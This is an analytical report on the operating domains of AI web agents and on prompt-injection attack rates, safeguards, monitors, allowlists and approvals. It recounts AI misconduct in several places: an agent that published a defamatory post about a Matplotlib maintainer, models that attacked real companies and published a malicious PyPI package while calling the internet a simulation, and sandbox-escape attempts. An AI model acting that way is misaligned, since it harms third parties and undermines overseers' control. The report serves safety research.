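If each attack attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about one in 10,000 per attempt.

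The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not fully so. It still works fairly well on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.4% implies 5.8% after 15 attempts and the measured rate was 4.8%. The formula works badly when an attacker keeps trying the same few tasks, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. In figures from February 2026 reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would make success almost certain within 25 independent attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The formula overstated the danger, but the single-attempt rate understated it by much more.

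Adaptation can matter even more than repetition. For coding tasks, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Both attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. The "safeguard" in this table is the one that inspects incoming content, and all the models used extended reasoning:

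| Model | Earlier attacker, no safeguard | Stronger attacker, no safeguard | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but clearly less robust against the stronger one. A developer who chose between them based on the earlier attacker's results would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker. Even with the safeguard on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 of Opus 5's scenarios.

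Anthropic considers this a stress test, not a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know the exact task and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Both reasons are reasonable, but they apply less on the open web, where an attacker can subscribe to a commercial agent and practise on it in private. A hostile review also creates a new attempt each time another customer's agent reads it, with no further work by the attacker. If a thousand agents read the review and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one does is again about 63%.

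How low the rate of successful attacks must be depends on what the agent can do. Vardanyan argues that even 1% is unacceptable for an agent with full access to a user's bank, email and company systems, and that detection methods reduce successful attacks but don't eliminate them. A much higher rate could be acceptable for an agent that can only compare fares. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

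### Sites and agents that react without malice

Most things that react to an agent aren't trying to hijack it. Site owners notice automated visitors and change their rules, block them, or show them a different page. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, describes one such change in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. After a surge of poor contributions from people using AI coding tools, the project began to require that each piece of new code come with a human who could show that they understood it. The situations an agent meets therefore depend partly on how other agents have behaved, so a developer can't sample every situation before deployment.

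Blocking an agent can also cause errors elsewhere. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools that try to collect its text. When the news site Ars Technica covered his story, it attributed quotations to him that it admitted AI had fabricated. Shambaugh guesses that a reporter's AI tool couldn't open the blog and produced plausible quotations instead. If that is right, an ODD for the tool should have covered what the tool does when it can't open a page.

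The agent may have to deal with another agent. Suppose a hotel uses one to answer questions and negotiate rates. Its answers will depend on what the travel agent has just written, and either developer could update its agent overnight. A test of the travel agent alone would miss failures that occur only when the two interact. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of model behaviour covers situations with several agents relatively thinly.

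It can also be hard to know whether the counterparty is an agent. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An ODD entry such as "deals only with human sellers" would therefore require a way to verify that a seller is human.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

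In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib through GitHub. Willison (2026) notes that it was responding to a task the project had labelled "good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because of the rule about human involvement. The project also reserves such tasks for new programmers who want to learn, and he had spent longer writing this one up than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

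The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The post presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in the discussion of its code. It later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

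The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

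A short file in plain English set the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", and a rule against being an "asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh points out that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

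Nobody has published full logs, so it is uncertain how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He bases the first figure partly on an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity that included the submission, the attack and the apology. If the operator ordered the post, the case is deliberate misuse and has less to do with the limits of an ODD.

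If the agent did act alone, an ODD made up of sites, data and permitted actions would not have prevented the attack. The agent was on a site it was supposed to use, and its operator had told it to comment and publish blog posts. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. An entry limiting the agent to projects that accept code from unsupervised agents would have kept it away from Matplotlib. But those projects also reject submissions, so the developer would still have had to test how the agent responds to a refusal.

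Another agent reacted similarly when volunteer editors banned it, publishing several blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Rejection is ordinary on any site where people review each other's work, so a developer can include it in tests as easily as a pop-up or an expired fare.

### Do attackers belong in an ODD or in a threat model?

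Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing people or conditions in those surroundings from harming the system. By this definition, the attack on Shambaugh was a safety failure, assuming nobody had tampered with the agent. A prompt injection involves both, because the hostile text takes control of the agent, which then sends out passwords or spends money.

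Attackers could reasonably be left out of the ODD, because security engineers already describe them in a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. An ODD describes conditions such as rain, whose frequency engineers can measure. Attackers pursue goals, so attacks that were rare last month may be common next month. Khlaaf agrees that safety and security engineering use different and sometimes opposing methods. She also warns that the scoring systems security teams use for vulnerabilities are a poor way to measure the harm an AI system might do to others.

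But Khlaaf also treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model and use its results. Engineers call this security-informed safety. It seems better for web agents, because separate safety and security teams could each do their work well and still miss a serious problem. Rathbun's operator took sensible security precautions for personal data, but apparently nobody assessed what the agent might do to other people. A safety team could make the opposite mistake by measuring errors on ordinary pages and treating hostile text as too rare to matter.

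Safeguards can also interfere with each other. To prevent misuse, Fable 5.1 has a filter that detects dangerous cybersecurity content and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, the filter sent 95% of requests to Opus 4.8, where 9.77% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the filter may have left Fable 5.1 with the easier attacks. Even so, a measure against misuse appears to have made the agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. A team that tested only whether the filter blocked misuse would have had no reason to look for this problem.

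Attack success rates also don't measure whether anyone would notice an attack. Khlaaf points out that in cybersecurity, a "red team" stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers usually use the term to mean probing a model for bad outputs. A company that runs an AI agent that books travel needs both kinds of test, because it may be able to cancel a fraudulent booking if it finds out within an hour.

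A developer could combine the two approaches by replacing the condition that no page contains misleading text with an assumption about the attacker. The travel agent's assumption might be: "Sellers and guests may write anything in listings and reviews, may know how the agent works, and may try as often as they like, but they can't alter the airline's own payment page." The agent still can't check whether a review is hostile, but it no longer needs to, because the domain includes hostile reviews. An outside tester could then try to break the developer's claim under this assumption. A successful attack through a review would count against the developer, but one through a compromised payment page would not.

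## Can an agent tell that it has left its domain, and can it stop safely?

A running agent has to notice when it has left its domain and then stop without doing harm, and agents can't yet do either reliably. The usual detectors compare an input with the model's training data rather than with the ODD, and most of their alarms are likely to be false. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during exercises that the prompts described as simulations. Only one of the models stopped because it recognised that its target was real. An agent can stop before it pays for a flight, but stopping doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

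### The world, the domain and the model's version of it

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike those a system was built or tested on. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed these methods for safety engineers and distinguished three sets. W is everything the system could meet. C is the ODD, the same set as W_ODD. M is the model's approximation of the ODD. It leaves out parts of C that the training data didn't cover well, and it has holes where the data were adequate but the model failed to learn from them.

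Their example is a car's traffic-sign detector. The right-hand column applies the same distinctions to a hypothetical travel agent whose ODD allows only pages in English:

| Where the situation lies | Traffic sign | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | A Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe | A checkout page in Korean |
| In the ODD, but poorly covered by the data | A rare European sign found in only a few training images | An English page selling a combined rail and air ticket |
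| In the ODD and in the data, but not learned | A sign the model missed because its training settings favoured the overall score | A common date picker that the model keeps misreading |

Only the top row describes a domain exit. The other two rows describe faults in the model, and a failure there counts against the developer's claim.

A detector built from training data can flag inputs outside M, but the developer needs to know whether the agent is outside C. Bensalem and colleagues criticize existing methods for identifying unusual inputs without determining whether the world is inside the ODD. The gap is probably wider for language models than for sign detectors. Training data drawn from much of the public web includes many Korean checkout pages, so a detector may not flag such a page even though the ODD excludes it.

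The kind of change also matters. In a covariate shift, the inputs x change but the right answer y for each input stays the same, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) doesn't. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. It is also a covariate shift if an airline moves its "Continue" button to the other side of the page, and a good agent should cope with that. In a semantic shift, the right answers change, as they would if clicking "Continue" used to hold a fare and now buys it.

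Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) note in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that most research tries to detect semantic shifts, because flagging covariate shifts as well can produce many false alarms. One technique they describe, LMD, hides part of an image, has a generative model fill the gap, and checks how well the result matches the original. A poor match suggests that the image is unfamiliar. On a website, this might flag a harmless change, such as a moved button, but miss a change in meaning that costs the user money.

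### What researchers have proposed for agents

Flehmig and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent in two layers. The first flags novel inputs, but a novel input doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong, because agents are supposed to adapt to new circumstances. The second layer shows a human operator what the agent is doing internally, so the operator can judge whether the agent has adapted or failed and trigger a fallback if necessary. For example, if the travel agent met an unfamiliar seat map, the operator might see that it had correctly worked out which seats were free, and let it continue.

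The proposal is conceptual and includes no test results. It also assumes that other measures have dealt with attackers and that the software and services around the agent don't fail, neither of which is a safe assumption on the live web.

Bensalem and colleagues want a system to respond in proportion to how far it has strayed from its domain. An ordinary guarantee no longer holds once any of its assumptions is breached, but under the "robust contract" they propose, a breach of size ε weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. An agent might therefore lose access to its payment tool before it has to stop altogether. This requires measuring the distance between situations, and they acknowledge that nobody has such a measure for the meanings that language models work with. The same obstacle keeps developers from stating how closely a page must resemble the ones they tested.

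Boundary tests are easier to set up. Hsu and colleagues want an agent to notice when it encounters something, or is asked to do something, outside the domain it was assessed for. It should then stop, decline or refer the matter to a person, depending on its profile. A market research agent should refuse to help with margin calls, and a payment agent should seek approval for amounts above its authority. If the agent carries on anyway, the bank's claim about its domain is false. Hsu and colleagues also want testers to include cases close to the boundary and record how long the agent takes to reach safety. Their draft reports no results.

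Both examples contain an obvious clue, because the request names a different job or the amount exceeds a known number. A harder boundary test would change the agent's environment but not its instructions.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that an agent visits 1,000 pages, of which one is outside its domain. A detector catches 95% of pages outside the domain and wrongly flags 2% of the pages inside it. It will probably catch the one bad page, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 good ones. The chance that a flagged page really is outside the domain is

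> P(outside | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4.5%

So more than 95% of the alarms are false, even though both of the detector's error rates look low. For half the alarms to be true, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.095%.

False alarms would also interrupt most bookings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful runs on live sites took a median of 64 browser commands. If the detector ran at every command, it would raise about 1.3 false alarms in a booking of that length. If the errors were independent, 73% of such bookings would have at least one false alarm.

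The detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct if the agent often leaves its domain. If 100 of the 1,000 pages were outside the domain, about 84% of alarms would be correct, but the agent would have to stop on about one page in ten, which is too often for it to be much use.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent detectors with the same error rates both had to agree before raising an alarm, they would raise only 0.4 false alarms per 1,000 pages, and about 69% of their alarms would be true. But they would miss nearly 10% of real exits, compared with 5% with one detector. Two language models reading the same page will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

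Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how rare such events can be. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed every flagged transcript. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. The flags weren't strictly false alarms, since many harmless transcripts contain web addresses. But a company can take its time reviewing old transcripts, while an agent with a fare on hold needs an answer within minutes.

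### Four exercises that reached the real internet

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the internet open, and neither company noticed. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

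Anthropic began looking for cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three on 30 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added the fourth on 9 September and examined the first three in depth.

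| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, then entered a security company's database | Called the internet a simulation | The session timed out as the model prepared another package |
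| An internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | Concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's system and read one person's details | Treated the system as part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

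The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. The model reached the real internet at about the 30th of nearly 1,900 actions. It soon met PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, and the model noted in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged the environment. When outside security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors.

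To test whether the model could have recognised this evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These instances classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because the model's operator had told it that everything was simulated, and realistic details are common in such exercises. The model therefore had a reason to discount what it saw. The results of a second experiment are harder to explain this way. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often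 as before. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never used its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

The research model did better, partly by luck. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong answer. In Anthropic's replays of the moment when it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

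Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It had correctly identified the company as real, so more evidence of that did not change its behavior, but evidence about permission did. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays of the original situation. That fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice prohibiting access, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited it. An agent can therefore identify its surroundings correctly and still be wrong about whether it is allowed to act there.

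### How Anthropic's judgement changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information, and the company thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It identified two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic called the incidents serious but found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to hide what had happened. It also found no proof that Mythos 5 was knowingly misleading anyone, and described its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak.

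Keeping both causes in the revised judgement seems right. The attacks wouldn't have happened in a sealed environment, but the experiments show that the false prompt doesn't fully explain them either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case that supports this. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access when it tested Mythos 5, and the model still took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic was investigating its own products throughout, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the four incidents separately.

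### A domain exit that nobody treated as one

These exercises had at least one clear operating condition: the model had no internet access. In fact, the models had access from the start, and each left its domain when it first connected to an outside system. The operators thought the software enforced the condition, so they had nobody watching for a breach in real time. The models had been told as a fact that they had no access, so they interpreted everything they found on that basis. The condition should have helped them recognise the edge of the domain, but it led them to think they were still inside.

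Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing such conditions as instructions. "You do not have internet access" becomes misleading if someone misconfigures a network, but an agent told "You should not access the internet" still knows not to use a connection it finds. The company also asks its testing partners to check the network before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when they can't complete one.

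The timing of a scope reminder also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript shortly before harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An ODD that appears only at the top of a long prompt may therefore have little influence by the time the agent reaches a payment page.

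A travel company could make a similar error by telling an agent that it is using a test account and then connecting a live card. During training, Mythos 5 once reasoned that buying a ticket with a colleague's credit card could be financial misuse, but bought it anyway because it correctly assumed it was in a sandbox. It might reason the same way when that assumption is wrong.

Anthropic has since built simulations that work as the harder kind of boundary test. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Another set of tasks, in ordinary software and data engineering, couldn't be finished without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so about 60% of the time, Opus 5 about 15%, and Mythos 5.1 almost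 never.

The newer models are clearly better, but the rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the models took harmful actions only when they treated something about the situation as fake in their reasoning, and they were correct. A test of whether an agent stops in the real world therefore has to convince the agent that the situation is real.

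The incidents also bear on Flehmig and colleagues' idea of showing an operator the agent's internal workings. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written down that it was causing harm. An operator should therefore look at the agent's actions both with and without its explanation of them.

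### What is a safe state for software?

For a car, the safe state is to be stationary and out of the way. Software has no single equivalent, because the harm done by stopping depends on what the agent has already done. For an agent booking a trip, three places to halt compare as follows:

| Where the agent halts | What is already binding | What happens if nobody steps in | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
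| Before payment | Nothing, or a fare on hold | The hold expires, and the fare may rise | Not needed |
| After buying the flight, before booking the hotel | The flight | The traveller has a ticket and nowhere to stay | Cancel the flight, if the fare allows it |
| After emailing the hotel | Whatever the email requested or revealed | The hotel may act on it | Send a correction |

Halting before payment is the best of these, and it is a natural point to ask for approval. Halting between linked bookings is worse than finishing or never starting. A developer can reduce the danger by reordering the steps. If the hotel offers free cancellation and the flight is non-refundable, the agent should book the hotel first, so that a halt in between leaves only a reservation that someone can cancel for free.

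Engineers have two ways to undo what a program has done. A rollback restores an earlier state, as when a database discards a half-finished change. It works only on systems the operator controls, such as the company's own travel records. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one, such as a refund or a correction. It usually depends on somebody else's cooperation, and it can cost money or fail. Nearly everything an agent does on other people's websites can be undone only by a compensating action.

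Some effects of an agent's actions can't be undone. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. A hotel that receives the wrong guest's passport number can delete the email, but the traveller can't be sure that nobody copied the number. For an agent that acts without approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that it can halt dangerous actions, limit damage, preserve important data, roll back changes and recover.

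Limits that seem sensible can interfere with a safe stop. The example ODD for business travel let the agent book but never cancel, so it couldn't undo a flight booking if the hotel booking failed. It also ended each session after 30 minutes, which could cut the agent off between the two bookings. Better rules would stop the agent from starting a purchase without enough time to finish the linked ones, and would let a person or a separate program cancel. The same reasoning suggests placing the checkpoints in Bensalem and colleagues' autonomy envelope just before actions that are hard to reverse.

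The agent also needs a working way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was impossible, and tried to abort, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's system. Anthropic later gave the research model a working command for ending an impossible task and told it that it would not be penalised for using it. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of the point where its target had shut down.

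Blocking an action is weaker than ending the task. In the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding product, a classifier can deny an action, but the agent may then choose another. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but in limited tests the model often responded by trying something similar. After three denials in a row, the product asks the user what to do. The classifier that Anthropic now uses in its own evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That suits an evaluation, where abandoning a task does little harm, but an agent booking travel that has already bought a flight may need to finish booking the trip or cancel it before it stops.

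### Handing over to someone who hasn't been watching

The remaining fallback is to hand over to a person. Hsu and colleagues see this handoff as the main risk for agents that ask for help, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. False alarms make this worse, since someone who has dismissed 20 harmless warnings will probably dismiss the next one too.

A company can measure whether its staff are checking the agent's actions before approving them. Hsu and colleagues propose recording how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. They also suggest occasionally inserting a clearly wrong proposal, such as a booking for the wrong month, and blocking it if the reviewer approves it. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the company should classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

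A test of the handoff would measure whether the agent asked at the right moment, how long the person took to respond and then to gain competent control, what information they received, and what the agent did in the meantime. The gap between responding and taking control matters for web tasks. A traveller may open the alert within a minute but need ten more to work out which flight the agent has bought and when the hotel offer expires. If the fare hold lasts only five minutes, the handoff has failed even though the person responded promptly.

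The agent's own summary may not be enough. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if the question was described as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The harness should therefore give the person its own record of purchases, messages and deadlines alongside the agent's account.

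Asking the agent specific questions also helps. In 75% of replays, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission. A traveller taking over a booking from an agent could similarly ask it which page stated that the fare was refundable.

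Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. An agent booking a trip overnight, for example, could let the fare hold expire and ask again in the morning.

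## How do bounded deployments avoid the problem, and where do the bounds leak?

An agent that can reach only a few known sites and tools has fewer ways to leave its domain, so it matters less that agents are poor at noticing when they do. Many developers therefore restrict an agent to an environment small enough to describe. Companies already use such agents in production, mostly on their own code. But these limits leave gaps, because people approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, permitted sites carry text from strangers, and a permitted action can have effects beyond the boundary. Even isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated from inside test environments that should have kept them apart, and about 700 of them attacked another company.

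### Seven ways to shrink the agent's world

A bounded deployment is meant to fit W, everything the agent may meet, inside W_ODD. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly from loosest to tightest, with the business-travel agent as the example.

| Method | What the agent can still reach | What enforces the limit | Cost to the travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked categories | Every site outside a few banned types | A list that the browser or harness checks | Almost none |
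| Approval before consequential actions | Everything, if a person agrees to the riskiest steps | The harness and the person | Someone has to be available |
| Per-task site limits | Sites that seem relevant to this booking | The browser, after a check for relevance | It may lose a useful site |
| Site allowlist | Listed sites only | A browser setting or network filter | It can't use an unlisted hotel's own site |
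| Read-only or cached access | Pages it can't change, or stored copies of them | The search tool or network filter | Fares may be old, and it can't book |
| Narrow tools with rules | A few commands, such as "hold fare" | Code in the harness | Someone has to build and maintain each tool |
| Closed world | Only what the deployer has supplied | Isolation from outside networks | It can't book a real flight |

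Developers often combine several of these bounds. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company runs its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return only stored pages.

### Blocked sites and requests for permission

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, can't open adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and it asks before opening financial sites. Anthropic warns in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that its lists probably miss some sites, and asks users to report omissions. A blocklist permits any site it doesn't name, so a new piracy site is inside the agent's operational design domain until someone lists it.

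Anthropic has also loosened this limit. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that the pilot version blocked financial services completely. The agent now asks the user first. This makes it more useful, since it can help with a bank statement, but the limit now depends on the user's attention.

Google's agent in Chrome asks for permission in three situations, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). It asks before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before completing a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential action. Chrome can check for a sensitive site by comparing its address with a list, but recognising that a click will complete a purchase is harder.

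Claude in Chrome needs the user's explicit permission to delete anything permanently or enter potentially sensitive information. Anthropic bans some other actions even with the user's permission, including making purchases, creating accounts and handling sensitive card or ID data. Under these rules, the agent could find a flight, but the traveller would have to pay for it. This avoids the worst mistakes but leaves the traveller with much less reason to delegate the trip.

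A request for permission also depends on software recognising that an action is risky. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always asks before using a connected tool that labels the action destructive. If the tool's developer forgets the label, that guarantee doesn't apply.

### Approvals given by reflex

Even when the software asks for permission at the right moment, people usually approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they are more critical when they have something substantial to read.

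Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when approving requests. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier in the product's automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

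The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers would be. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, but the gap between the classifier and the testers is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

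By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of these rules let the agent run practically anything. Even a rule that permits only Python, for example, lets the agent run programs that can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that, in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy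 a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors were independent, a session of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one needless block. That is tolerable for coding, because the agent can usually find another way to proceed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

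Shavit and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a person needs enough context to understand what they are approving, but has less time for each decision as the number of decisions grows. The travel company would therefore do better to ask for approval once per trip, at the payment screen, than at every step.

### Limiting the agent to certain sites

Chrome's "agent origin sets" limit an agent to sites relevant to its current task. An origin is roughly a site's address, as in the same-origin policy. The model that plans the task can propose a new origin, but a separate gating function decides whether to allow it. That function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly.

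In the full design, Chrome divides approved origins into those the agent can only read and those where it can also click and type. The browser can withhold everything else from the model, even an advertisement from another site in a permitted page. Chrome also checks web addresses the model generates and allows only known, public ones, because an invented address could carry private data to whoever runs the site.

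An agent booking a hotel might be allowed to read a review site but type only on the hotel's site. If a review contained an instruction to enter the traveller's passport number on a stranger's site, the browser could block this even if the model tried to comply. But if the instruction was to post the number in a public question box on the hotel's site, the origin sets would allow it.

The gating function can also block a site the agent needs, such as the only one that sells a particular rail ticket, or admit one the agent doesn't need. In the first version, described in December 2025, Chrome tracked only the sites where the agent could act, so these sets didn't limit what it could read. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find until Google sees how the limits affect people's tasks.

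With an allowlist, an administrator decides in advance which sites are acceptable. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive list and expanding it over time. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes similar controls for the cloud version of Codex. A developer can turn internet access off, allow only listed domains, or allow everything. They can also restrict the agent to request types that normally only retrieve information.

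Allowlists can block legitimate work. In a forum post called *Codex with 'unrestricted internet access' are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user complained that even with the setting for full access, Codex couldn't reach custom domains, only common software sites such as GitHub and PyPI. Those sites are useful to a coding agent, but anyone can publish on them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

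Anthropic advises users of its browser agent to avoid sites that contain material from unknown users. A travel-booking agent that followed this advice strictly would have to avoid most hotel sites with guest reviews.

### Reading stored pages

An agent that reads stored copies of pages doesn't contact the live sites. A site's owner therefore can't respond to the agent's request with a special page, and the agent can't reveal private data by requesting a page from the site. Codex searches the web this way by default, using an index that OpenAI maintains. The copies may still contain hostile text that someone posted before OpenAI stored them, and they are a poor source for anything that changes quickly, such as the price of a flight.

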